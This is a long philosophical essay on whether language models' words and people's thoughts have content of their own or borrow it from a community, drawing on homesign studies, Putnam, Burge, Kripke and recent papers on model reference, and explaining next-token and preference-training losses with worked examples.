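The nearest cases are deaf people who cannot hear speech and have never been exposed to a sign language. They invent gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their hearing families. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who had paid jobs but had never attended school regularly. The researchers compared them with four hearing Spanish speakers who had not been to school and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language.

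All four homesigners could identify money and compare its value. When they retold short films to a friend or relative, they used their fingers for numbers, and one held up nine fingers for a film that showed ten sheep in a pen. When the researchers showed them cards with no time limit, the homesigners always held up the right number of fingers for up to three items. For larger sets they were exactly right only 44 per cent of the time, though usually close. In other tasks they had to match the number of items they had seen, or the number of times the experimenter had knocked on their fist. With more than three items, they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the Spanish speakers and 94 per cent for the signers.

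The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put some objects in a box and held up that many fingers. Then she stirred the objects, removed one, doubled them or left them alone, and asked how many there were now. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97 per cent of trials when the number had not changed, and never when it had.

This is harder for Fodor to explain than the results on aphasia. If a child can learn "seven" only because she can already think of seven, we might expect an adult who never learned the word to be able to match seven knocks. *Exact number concepts depend on language* reports a similar limit among the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Amazon whose adults vary widely in how far they can count. They matched sets exactly only up to the highest number they could count to, and approximately beyond that. Fodor could reply that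 people who fail these tasks have the concept of seven but no way to keep track of seven things. The box experiment gives this reply some support, because the homesigners knew that taking one object away gave a different number even when they could not say which number.

Spaepen and colleagues suggest that a tally system, an abacus or Arabic numerals might do the same job as a list of counting words, so the result does not show that exact numbers require grammar or conversation. These are all public tools, so this would fit Sellars's view better than the view that people are born with the numbers. But it would support him only on numbers above three or so, and the homesigners thought about plenty of other things.

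### Believers who fail a test of belief

Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. Two studies in Nicaragua are relevant to this claim. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf children at a newly expanded school in Managua began to create a sign language, and children who came later developed it further. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared eight adults from the first group with ten younger signers. Their test, as described by Scientific American, used pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. To pass, people had to understand that the boy who left does not know where the toy is now.

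The older signers of the emerging sign language had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they did not show that they understood false belief. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also came to understand false belief better. The signers already had some language, so the study concerns how much language a person has, not whether they have any.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, along with six signers from the first Managua group and several unschooled Spanish speakers. The homesigners did as well as the others at working out what another person could see, how an object looked from the other side of a table, and what a photograph showed after the scene had changed (the false photograph test). They did worse than both other groups on false belief,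 even though the researchers had designed the test to need as little language as possible. The other groups sometimes failed too. The homesigners lacked schooling as well as language, but most of the Spanish speakers also had little schooling.

If the test measures the concept of belief, these adults seem to be a counterexample to Davidson. They hold jobs, compare prices and tell others what happened in a film, so it would be very odd to say they have no beliefs. They make a stronger case than the two-year-old who thinks the ball is under the bed, since nobody can say they are too young. As with the two-year-old, Davidson can reply that he required less than the test does. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also warns against treating these tests as a measure of everything people understand about minds. The homesigners also understand that a photograph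 can be out of date, which is close to the contrast between how things seem and how they are.

Grice's account has a similar problem. It implies that the homesigner who holds up nine fingers intends his friend to form a belief, and to form it because he recognises that intention. If the homesigner barely understands what a belief is, it is hard to see how he could intend this, yet he plainly tells his friend about the sheep. A defender of Grice can reply that someone can intend to change a person's beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false. Even so, the homesigners' communication suggests that people can mean things by their gestures with a much simpler grasp of minds than Grice described.

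Language seems to help people think about thoughts. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of deaf children whose language was delayed. Their vocabulary and their understanding of sentences such as "He thinks that the toy is under the bed" predicted how well they understood false belief, even on tests that used hardly any language. This fits the story of Jones, but that story concerns only the concept of thought, and most of these children's thoughts were not about thoughts.

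### What infants and animals represent

Psychologists can also study infants who have not learned language. In one test, a child watches up to three objects go into a box, but the experimenter secretly keeps one back. The child takes out the others, and the experimenter times how long the child keeps searching for the missing one. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* says that studies have found this ability to keep track of a few objects in infants, monkeys, fish and horses. The paper also reports that late exposure to a first language makes deaf children worse with small quantities, so language may still affect an ability that does not require it.

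Fedorenko and colleagues add that apes, crows, elephants and octopuses solve difficult problems. Such behaviour often has more than one possible explanation. Suppose an ape knows that one of two cups holds a grape, sees that one is empty and takes the other. She may have reasoned that the grape is in one cup or the other and not in the empty one, so it must be in the remaining one. Or she may simply have avoided the empty cup. Only the first explanation requires her to have something like the concepts of "or" and "not".

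Sellars's distinction between two kinds of inference fits this example. In *Mental Events* (1981), he accepted that animals have representational systems, which work like maps and help them get around. Evolution can produce such systems, as it did in bees, and their representations can describe an object as being a certain way. But animals' systems contain nothing that works as "not", "or", "if" or "all". A dog may go from smelling smoke to expecting fire because the two have often gone together, without ever representing that where there is smoke, there is fire. Sellars named this kind of inference after David Hume, and the kind that uses logical words after Aristotle.

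This concession weakens the second step of the parity argument. If an animal's map shows food behind a rock and there is none, the map is wrong, so it has content that can be true or false. No speaker gave it that content. On this point Sellars ended up close to agreeing with Chisholm. He can still say that a person's conceptual thoughts depend on training in a language. Couto describes an intermediate position of this kind, on which animals have thoughts that differ in kind from ours. The parity argument then has to be about conceptual thought, not everything that goes on in a person's mind.

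Brandom distinguishes sentience, the capacity to feel and perceive, which people share with many animals, from sapience, the grasp of concepts. Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, asked him whether the complicated social lives of great apes blur the border between the two. He answered that it is a "sharp, bright line". He agreed with the psychologist Michael Tomasello that some primates treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate, but he saw no evidence that they keep separate track of commitments and entitlements, or of what follows from them. Unlike Searle, Brandom does not think that sapience requires sentience, so he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not have concepts.

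### Which findings would count against the social accounts

Sellars, Davidson and Brandom can accept that people reason while their language areas are silent, that S.O. can divide without grammar and that crows solve problems. Homesigners look like a more serious threat, but they live with families who respond to the same things and to their gestures. That is most of what Davidson required, since he did not think that two speakers need a shared language. When a homesigner retold a film and left out a number, his friend would ask for it, and he would answer. This is very close to making a claim and answering a challenge, as Brandom requires. The homesigners therefore show that thought does not need a conventional language, which counts against Sellars if he meant that kind of language, but they do not show that thought is possible without other people.

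A creature that had never communicated would count against Davidson if it discovered that it had been wrong, rather than merely switching behaviour. A child with no training in any shared signs would count against Sellars if it reasoned with "not" and "or". A creature outside any practice of giving reasons would be a problem for Brandom if it noticed that two of its beliefs could not both be true and worked out which to give up. If apes turned out to keep score of one another's commitments, he would only have to count them as sapient.

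It would be unethical to raise a child without any communication to see whether thought develops without language. Fedorenko and colleagues mention one case of an abused child who was deprived of language, but they call the evidence from it more controversial. Octopuses may be a better test. Most live alone, and they hatch without a parent to teach them, so an octopus does not get its representations from others of its kind. If the way it solves problems could be explained only by reasoning with concepts, all three philosophers would be wrong about where concepts come from. They could reply that an octopus has only a very good map and reliable habits, not concepts. But if they would give that reply whatever an octopus did, no experiment could count against them, and their case would depend entirely on their argument that only other people can supply a norm of correctness.

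## Whether depending on a community makes human thought borrowed

Even if Sellars, Davidson and Brandom are right that nobody could think with concepts without other people, it would not follow that people borrow their thoughts. People can depend on one another in at least three ways, and only one of them makes content derived. The parity argument does not distinguish between these ways, so it implies that content is derived either for both people and models or for neither.

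### Swimmers, signs and aunts

A father teaches his daughter to swim. She would not have learned without him, but if he forgot how to swim tomorrow, she would still know how.

The road sign depends on people differently. They could think about harbours before they put the sign up, and if they changed what arrows mean, the sign's content would change even though nobody had touched it.

A woman is an aunt because of her relation to other people. She is an aunt only if her brother or sister has a child, so she can become one while asleep on the other side of the world. Her sibling does not need to be an aunt already to make her one.

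| Kind of dependence | Example | Can it change when only the other people change? | Must somebody else have had it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from others | Knowing how to swim | No | No, since somebody once worked it out |
| Being given something by others | A road sign's content | Yes | Yes |
| Being related to others | Being an aunt | Yes | No |

Content is derived only if it depends, as the sign's does, on something else that already has content. If people depend on their community only as the swimmer or the aunt depends on others, their thoughts are not borrowed, even if they could not have had those thoughts alone.

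People also cannot have borrowed all their content from one another, because the first speakers had no earlier speakers to borrow it from. Some human content must therefore have come about in another way, though this does not show that ours did.

### What the three social accounts imply

On Sellars's account, a toddler who has just started saying "red" is much like a clock that ought to strike on the quarter hour. Only her parents understand the rule that makes her right or wrong. Any content her noise has at this stage comes from them, so it is derived. Later she connects the word with what she sees, concludes and does. She learned to make those connections from her parents, but she can now make them without their help, just as a child can swim without the father who taught her.

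The grown child still depends on others for the standard for "red", which on Sellars's view exists only as long as people keep it up. But she now helps to keep it up, so she is not merely borrowing it, just as a new citizen does not borrow her vote because elections existed before her. Sellars's account therefore implies that children begin with borrowed words and gradually come to have their own.

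In Davidson's kitchen example, the mother does not give the boy's sound "tay" its content by deciding what it is about, even though she can already think about tables. She adds a second response to the same table, and on Davidson's account her own thoughts once depended on someone else's responses in the same way. The relation can also lie in the past. The shipwrecked man can think because of conversations he once had, just as a widow is a widow because of a marriage that has ended. Davidson's account implies that thought is relational, but it does not require thought to be borrowed.

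Brandom makes the relation mutual. The content of Ann's claim depends on how Ben treats it, and the content of Ben's claim depends on how Ann treats it. This could not get started if people needed content of their own before they could give it to each other, just as two penniless people cannot make each other rich by lending. But mutual dependence would be no problem if content were like marriage, since two unmarried people can make each other married. Whether content is like that depends on whether people can hold one another to commitments before their words have content, which is where Brandom's account of norms was weakest.

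### Haugeland and the community's content

One could still say that the community as a whole lends thought its content. John Haugeland came close to this in *The Intentionality All-Stars* (1990), which assigned theories of intentionality to the bases of a baseball diamond. As Veit (2022) describes it in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, the philosophers on first base, such as Fodor, found original content in the mind. Those on second base, such as Dennett, asked when it is useful to describe something as having beliefs. Haugeland put himself on third base with Sellars, Brandom and Martin Heidegger. On their view, original content belongs to a social institution, which a community maintains by making its members conform. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* quotes a passage in which Haugeland compares things that have content to tools and ritual objects, and writes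 that "only in virtue of such culturally instituted roles can tokens have contents at all".

In an earlier paper, *Heidegger on Being a Person*, Haugeland (1982) had explained how such roles could arise. His free reading of Heidegger begins with creatures who are conformists by nature. They imitate their neighbours and censure those who do things differently. They need to be able to tell things apart and to change one another's habits, but they do not need thought or language. Their habits end up in clusters, just as range animals that like company end up in herds, whatever else determines where the herds form. Haugeland calls the clusters norms because the creatures punish anyone who strays.

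Norms of this kind sort things into roles. Even if players learned chess only by having bad moves punished, they would still have to tell the king from the other pieces, because many norms concern the same king. Tools have roles too. Someone who carves graffiti with a screwdriver is misusing it, however well the carving goes, because screwdrivers have a proper use. An ape that gets bananas with a stick cannot misuse the stick, because the stick has no proper use. Haugeland treats words as a special sort of equipment and sums this up in the slogan "All intentionality is instituted referral". The word "harbour" is about harbours in roughly the way that a screwdriver is for screws.

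Haugeland does not treat a community's practice as something separate that lends content to its members, even if the practice is the first thing to have content. He says that norms have a life of their own, as a herd can outlive the animals in it, but also that people are related to the overall pattern as baseball games are to baseball. Baseball consists entirely of its games, yet nothing would count as a game of baseball without it. Baseball did not first have home runs of its own and then give them to the players. People depend on the practice in the way that being an aunt depends on having a niece or nephew, though here the relation is to a very large group.

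The members' remaining role is to answer for what they do. Haugeland imagines a community whose members are whole beehives. If one bee visits a forbidden flower, the other hives sting her sisters. Stinging any bee suppresses what her whole hive has been doing, so the hive changes its ways. Haugeland calls the hive, not the bee, a unit of accountability, just as adults who spank a child for stealing are punishing the child and not her fingers. Without members who can be made to change, there would be no censure, and so no norms or words. Each member also helps to enforce the norms. She can censure even her own failures, because doing something and censuring a failure to do it are separate habits.

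Haugeland adds that people try to make one life out of their many roles. He compares someone who makes no such attempt with a device that finds a strong move in any chess position but has no overall sense of trying to win. In his view, the device does not really play chess.

The 1982 paper does not discuss language models, but its account applies to them. If words have content because of their place in a practice, a word that a model produces could have the same content as a word that a person speaks. The difference would be whether the producer can be held to account for the word, which is a separate question from whether the word means anything. Haugeland says that people never hold equipment to account, however badly it performs, so nobody could hold a model to account for its words unless it is more than equipment.

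According to Veit, Haugeland saw that the account leaves out animals and people who have grown up alone, and the evidence about infants and animals makes it hard to accept for all content. Haugeland himself also objected that a whole community can be wrong. The 1982 version can't allow for this, because it treats a community's norms as just the clusters into which its habits fall. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him calling this failure a "fatal flaw". Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, would drop the terms "original" and "derived" and the idea that intentionality is a single thing. That would end the dispute about borrowing in its present form, but the sign, the swimmer and the aunt would still depend on other people in different ways.

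### Elms, arthritis and names

In some cases people plainly do borrow. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* She knows that both are trees, and she has the same beliefs about both. Yet if she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false. Her word "beech" refers to beeches even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms. Putnam's explanation is that she defers to experts on trees, using "beech" for whatever they use it for.

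This is borrowing by the definition, because the experts could tell beeches from elms before she used the word, and they supply the part of its content that she cannot. She supplies some of the content herself, since she can conclude that a beech is a tree. Deferring to others also requires somebody who isn't deferring. If everyone used "beech" for whatever the experts meant and there had never been any experts, the word would not distinguish beeches from elms.

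Another of Putnam's examples shows dependence on the world rather than on other speakers, though it can look like deference. He imagines a planet just like ours, except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, which he calls XYZ. Long before anyone knew chemistry, people here used "water" for H₂O and people there used the same sound for XYZ. No expert on either planet could have told them so, and the difference came from the stuff around them.

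The American philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that deference also affects the content of beliefs. His argument addresses a possible objection that Putnam's examples concern only words, and that the person who says "beech" has a rather vague thought. Burge describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor answers that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

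Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and private history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" more widely, for a group of ailments that can affect the thigh. There, what he says to his doctor may be true. But he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because nobody in that community, including him, has our concept of arthritis. The content of his belief is different only because other people use the word differently.

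Jackman (1996), in *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, describes an apparent conflict. We ordinarily interpret people by their community's usage, but it also seems that what someone thinks must finally depend on her own attitudes and behaviour. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson sided with the individual, denying that we have to give a person's words the meaning they have in his community. On his view, if the doctor can work out that the patient uses "arthritis" for aches in joints and thighs alike, that may be what the patient means, in which case his only mistake is about how doctors use the word.

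The patient does not behave like someone with his own meaning for the word, though Davidson is right that a good doctor would consider this. When corrected, he gives up the belief instead of saying "I was using it more widely than you do", because he was trying all along to talk about the condition that doctors treat. His readiness to accept correction is one of his own attitudes, and it helps to explain why the community's usage counts for him. This makes Jackman's conflict less sharp.

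The third case concerns names. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke described how a name can pass along a chain of speakers. Somebody gives a child a name, others pick it up, and centuries later a person who knows almost nothing about the bearer can still refer to him. Kripke added the condition that a person who hears a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to her pet aardvark, the chain breaks, and her word refers to the aardvark. Most of what people can say about the dead, or about places they have never visited, seems to depend on chains like this.

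### A model that writes "Peano"

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's words can refer in the same way. Suppose Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Peano, reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The text must therefore be about Peano, since it would be true if it were about the man who fits Luke's description.

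If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen locate the difference in history, since Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. What Luke knows about Peano doesn't explain the difference, because the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is wrong.

A common argument against models is that they receive only strings of symbols and have never encountered the things the symbols stand for. Luke has never met Peano either, and the article he read was also a string of symbols. The history of the name connected the article with Peano, though Luke did not know that history. A model trained on the same article receives a string with the same history, so its lack of contact with Peano is no reason to deny that its word "Peano" refers to him.

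They conclude that if a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, its word refers to Peano. They leave open whether a model does belong, though they count the ordinary way current models converse as some evidence that it does. They also consider whether a speaker needs a certain intention. At most, she must intend to use the word for whatever it stands for in her community, not for whoever fits her beliefs, since otherwise Luke would have referred to Gödel. She need not be able to state this intention. A small child can have it, and they warn against expecting more of a model than of a child.

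Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. Eventually he writes "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, makes the mistake about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy has joined our community and refers to Peano. The example shows that text can be enough of a connection for someone who can already want things and mean things. It is weaker evidence about models, because people dispute what a model can want or mean.

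### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that a model can do even what the child does. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, which models lack.

Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she mistakes what is plainly a piece of sports equipment for the animal, and everyone around her takes her to mean the equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention, not her hearers' natural reading, determines which kind of bat she was talking about. They allow that she can also borrow her meaning from another speaker. If she overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can report that someone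 said a bat is stuck in the window, and the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported.

They accept that Luke refers to Peano, but they reject "weak deference", the idea that getting a word from a community is enough to borrow its reference. Borrowing also takes an intention to defer, as Kripke's aardvark shows. The intention can be implicit. Luke does not have to think about the article's author, as long as reading the article gave him a concept of Peano and that concept explains why he writes the name. If he later called his aardvark "Peano", he would need a second concept to explain his new use of the name.

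Why couldn't a model have an implicit intention like Luke's? Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

- Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often not words, and replaces each with a number. Nothing in the numbers marks them as language, and networks of the same design also work on images or proteins.
- Training rewards the model for predicting the next token. If it has implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens follow which.
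- When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the places and a train that connects them. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, and they conclude that it has no memories of either place.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model represents "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the start of processing. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a transformer, the design behind current models, then adjusts the representation of each word to fit the words around it, so "bat" is represented differently next to "cave" than next to "cricket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the difference still concerns only text. But their own account of implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically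 with their properties, and whether a model has such units is partly a question for experiments. Concluding that it has none because its training rewarded prediction comes close to the mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

On their view, the model's sentences seem to mean something only because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call this "ersatz" meaning and compare it to the meaning someone might give the ants' trail. It can be useful, since a reader who asks which mammals can fly and sees "a bat" will take it to mean the animal and learn something true.

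Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, but only because the copier preserves what the author wrote, and a model does not simply copy. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model still passes on meaning, because it is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means completely different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same connections and produce the same output as one trained on English text, so it cannot be sensitive to what the text means.

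This argument seems to count against Luke as well. If the community had always used "Peano" for somebody else and the article had read exactly the same, Luke would have sent the same text, but nobody concludes that his word refers to no one. Burge similarly imagined his patient in another community, and concluded that the content of the patient's thoughts came partly from the community. So the imagined community shows that a model's words do not get their content from inside the model. Those words may have no content, or their content may be borrowed.

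The need for an intention is therefore the stronger part of their case. If they are right about it, the parity argument fails at its first step, because a model's words have no content, not even content derived from the community, and only people borrow content from it.

### Why words may ask less than thoughts

Grindrod takes the opposite view of the model's words but agrees that its training gives little reason to credit it with thoughts. Many philosophers hold that an inner state is about something only if it has a function involving things in the world, as the frog's state has the function of detecting flies. Predicting the next word seems to involve only words. Grindrod points out that a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing would probably predict it just as well. Later training on human feedback may give the model a function involving the world,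 but Grindrod thinks this training changes the model too little to give content to states that had none.

The model's sentences could still have meaning, because anyone who uses a word relies on an existing language. Emma Borg points out that even if Grice was right that words first got their meaning from speakers' intentions, people might follow the resulting conventions without having such intentions each time.

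Grindrod develops this with an idea from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who doubted Kripke's condition. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood his informants and applied it to the island, and it became the island's name even though he intended to use it as they did. Evans concluded that a name depends on a practice, a body of information that people associate with the thing. Producers of the practice can recognise the thing and add to what people know about it, while consumers only take up the information, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle".

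Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored information about names, and even before further training some can tell from "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" that "Barbara" names a person and "NHS" an organisation. But they depend on people who deal with the named things directly. Grindrod thinks this does not make them lesser users, because consumers of a name use it "in the fullest sense".

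Evans himself thought that a consumer must intend to join the practice, partly because one sound can belong to several practices. Grindrod drops this requirement, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist on, and suggests that the conversation that follows might settle which meaning an ambiguous word had. That would work for "a bat is a mammal", where the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear, but not for an ambiguous sentence that nobody follows up.

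The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains meaning without the intention. She compares words to devices that survive because they do something useful for both speaker and hearer. A use of a word gets its meaning from this line of descent, whatever is in the speaker's mind. The ants' trail has no such history. A program that picks each word based only on the previous one reproduces words with little sensitivity to why people use them. Grindrod thinks a large model has picked up enough of the reasons for its words to belong to the line of descent, though in a very different way from a person. This depends on how much a model learns about what words are for, which is harder to establish than whether it uses them well.

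If Grindrod is right, the parity argument moves too quickly from a model's words to a person's thoughts, because a word can have content without expressing a thought. Burge's example of the patient links the content of words to the content of thoughts, but only for thoughts that involve deference.

### One sentence, two sources

Suppose the patient tells his doctor, "Arthritis can spread to the thigh", and a model produces the same sentence when asked about a sore thigh. The accounts disagree about what the sentence expresses in each case.

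| Account | The patient's sentence | The model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | False, and about arthritis, because of the history of the word | The same, if the model belongs to the community |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | False, and about arthritis, because he implicitly defers to doctors | Neither true nor false until a reader gives it a meaning |
| Grindrod | False, and expresses a belief | False, with no belief behind it |
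| Davidson | Possibly true, if he uses the word in his own way | Meaningless, without a history with the things the words are about |

On the accounts that give the model's sentence a meaning, it and the patient's sentence are false for the same reason, because arthritis affects joints and the thigh is not a joint. The patient and the model both borrow that standard from doctors.

The patient also has his own experience of arthritis, which has hurt his wrists for years, so he is more than a consumer of the word, even though he does not know exactly what it covers. He also has a pain in his thigh. When the doctor corrects him, he gives up the belief that it is arthritis, but he can still think about the pain and wonder what it is. On Sellars's account, he needed a community to learn to think of it as a pain at all, but he does not depend on others to settle which pain he has in mind. The model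 has many people's descriptions of thigh pain but no body in which to feel it. If a user corrects it, it may well produce a different sentence, but it has no pain of its own to keep thinking about.

### Four verdicts

Someone who thinks that every word works like "beech" will hold that both people and models borrow all their content. That content must come from somewhere, and it cannot all come from other people. Dennett's source was natural selection, which he thought designed us much as engineers design machines. But natural selection has no thoughts about flies or harbours to pass on, so we do not derive our content from it in the sense at issue. Haugeland's community is a better candidate, because its norms outlive any one member. But on his account the whole pattern consists entirely of its individual cases, so the community had no content to lend before it had members.

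Someone who thinks that all content is relational and that models already belong to the practice could conclude that neither humans nor models borrow their content. She would have to explain away Putnam's elm and Burge's arthritis examples, perhaps as Davidson did, though he would not have counted a text-trained model as a speaker. Veit argues that philosophers should take seriously the more radical view that nothing has content, in which case there is nothing to borrow.

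Searle, Fodor and Chisholm could hold that only models borrow, because on their view a person's thoughts have content before she has any words. They can allow that the patient relies on doctors, because he can do so only by having a thought of his own, that his condition is whatever doctors call "arthritis". Many defenders of the participation reply also conclude that only models borrow, because they count people as taking part in the practice they depend on and models as copying from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this conclusion because they think models cannot borrow.

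The remaining verdict is that people and models both borrow some content, but only people also have some of their own. Sellars and Brandom could accept this, since a practice can include both experts and people who defer to them. Grindrod, who treats models as consumers of names that other people produce, could accept it too. This verdict fits the cases best because it leaves the patient with both a borrowed standard for "arthritis" and a thought about his own pain. But the cases support only the claim that people have some content of their own. To show that models have none, the verdict's defenders must argue either that a model has learned only how people use "arthritis" and not how they ought to use it, or that descriptions of other people's joints can never connect it to actual joints.

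## Whether training teaches a model norms or only regularities

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and nothing marks the sentences as correct or incorrect. A model trained only this way might learn how people use "arthritis" without learning how they ought to use it. In later stages, people or other models judge its answers. Philosophers who share Brandom's theory of meaning disagree about whether these judgments are enough to teach a model norms.

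### Predicting what people wrote

When a network learns to predict text, training makes a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token the writer used next:

loss = −ln p(next token)

Suppose a text begins "A whale is a" and the next word is "mammal". If the network gives "mammal" a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.51. The training program then changes the network's connections slightly to reduce the loss. If the probability of "mammal" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

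This rewards accuracy about what writers say, which can come apart from accuracy about whales. Imagine 100 texts that begin with these words and contain no other clue. Ninety writers continue with "mammal" and ten, who are wrong, continue with "fish". Here is how two networks would do:

| | Probability of "mammal" | Probability of "fish" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
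| Network B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Network B is closer to the truth about whales but has the higher loss, because it gave so little probability to what ten of the writers wrote. No network can get a lower loss on these texts than Network A, whose probabilities match how often the writers used each word.

Real texts do contain other clues. "Fish" is more likely to come next in an old sailor's journal than in a zoology textbook, and a network lowers its loss by learning the difference. Texts also contain corrections. If one character in a novel says that a whale is a fish, another may answer that it breathes air, and a network that predicts such answers well has learned something about which remarks people object to. Her parents' replies might likewise reveal the toddler's mistake about the cat, which a record of everything she had called "dog" would not.

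Being able to predict objections is different from being subject to them. An anthropologist might learn which steps in a ritual dance make the elders shout. If she predicts a shout and none comes, her prediction was wrong, but she has not danced badly, because she isn't dancing. She may still know the norms of the dance as well as anyone in the village. Similarly, a model could have learned what counts as correct in our use of words even if its own words did not count as correct or incorrect. An argument that its words do not count as either therefore does not show that it has failed to learn our norms.

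### Training on people's preferences

The usual way of training a model on people's rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe its three steps:

1. People read several answers to the same prompt and rank them.
2. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a score.
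3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is its score for the answer that people preferred, r₂ is its score for the other answer, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt is "What colour is a basketball?" and a rater prefers "Orange" to "Red". If the reward model scores "Orange" at 2 and "Red" at 1, its loss is 0.31. If it has them the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order.

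In the last step, developers look for the version of the language model that makes the average of the following as large as possible:

r − β · KL

Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they were before this step, and β sets how heavily to penalize that movement. If "Orange" has become four times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is β times ln 4, or about 1.39β. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

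Developers can also write down principles, for example that an answer should be honest, and have another model judge which of two answers fits them better. Training then uses these verdicts in place of human rankings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its set of principles a constitution.

### The orange ball

A child points at an orange ball and says "Red". Her mother says "No, that one's orange", then holds up a tomato and says "This is red". After enough such exchanges, the child stops calling orange things red.

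Preference training has much the same structure as the child's training. Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, breaks training into units with four parts: a stimulus, the trainee's response, the trainer's response to that, and a change in how the trainee will respond in future. For the child, these are the ball, the word "Red", her mother's "No", and the change in her habits. For the model, they are the question about basketballs, its answer, the score, and the change in its connections.

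The rater who ranks "Orange" above "Red" is a trainer in Sellars's sense as much as the mother is, since she also has the concepts and knows which answer is right. But she has less contact with the trainee, because her rankings train the reward model, which then scores many answers that no human reads. It is as if the mother showed a babysitter a few dozen examples of what to praise and then left the house. If the babysitter mistakenly concluded from the examples that long sentences should be praised, the child would learn to speak in long sentences.

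The model meets Sellars's standard for a trainee, as laboratory rats do. Training it is more like encouraging a child than like repairing the clock in Sellars's example, which can go wrong but cannot be trained. When the clock strikes at twenty past the hour, a repairer finds the faulty part and replaces it, which fixes only that fault. Nobody who trains a model knows which of its connections make it call basketballs red. A rater judges its answer, and the adjustment that follows may also change what it says about pumpkins and traffic cones.

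A child and a model still receive correction differently. Brandom thinks of training as a loop in which the learner acts and then perceives the result. A child who hears her mother say "No" both perceives the correction and is lastingly changed by it. In preference training, the score changes the model's connections, but the model does not read the score. A user can later tell the model that it is wrong, and the model does read that, but the remark usually leaves its connections unchanged, so it may give the same wrong answer to the next person who asks.

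This difference is not decisive on Sellars's account of trainees, since a rat can also change without understanding that anyone has corrected it. It matters more on Davidson's account, because a learner can discover that she was wrong only if she connects the correction with what she said. A model can make that connection within a conversation, where it has access to both its earlier answer and the user's objection. We can still ask, as Davidson did about the dog at the oak, whether the model discovers a mistake or only switches to a different answer.

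### Learning what follows from what

Many arguments against language models start from how the models learned and conclude that they can only have picked up which words tend to go together. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this reasoning because they hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. On their view, we cannot tell whether a model has meanings from its design, training text and objective, so we have to examine those relations instead. Sellars's example of bees makes this plausible. Natural selection favoured bees that left more offspring, yet it produced a dance that bees use to tell the hive about food.

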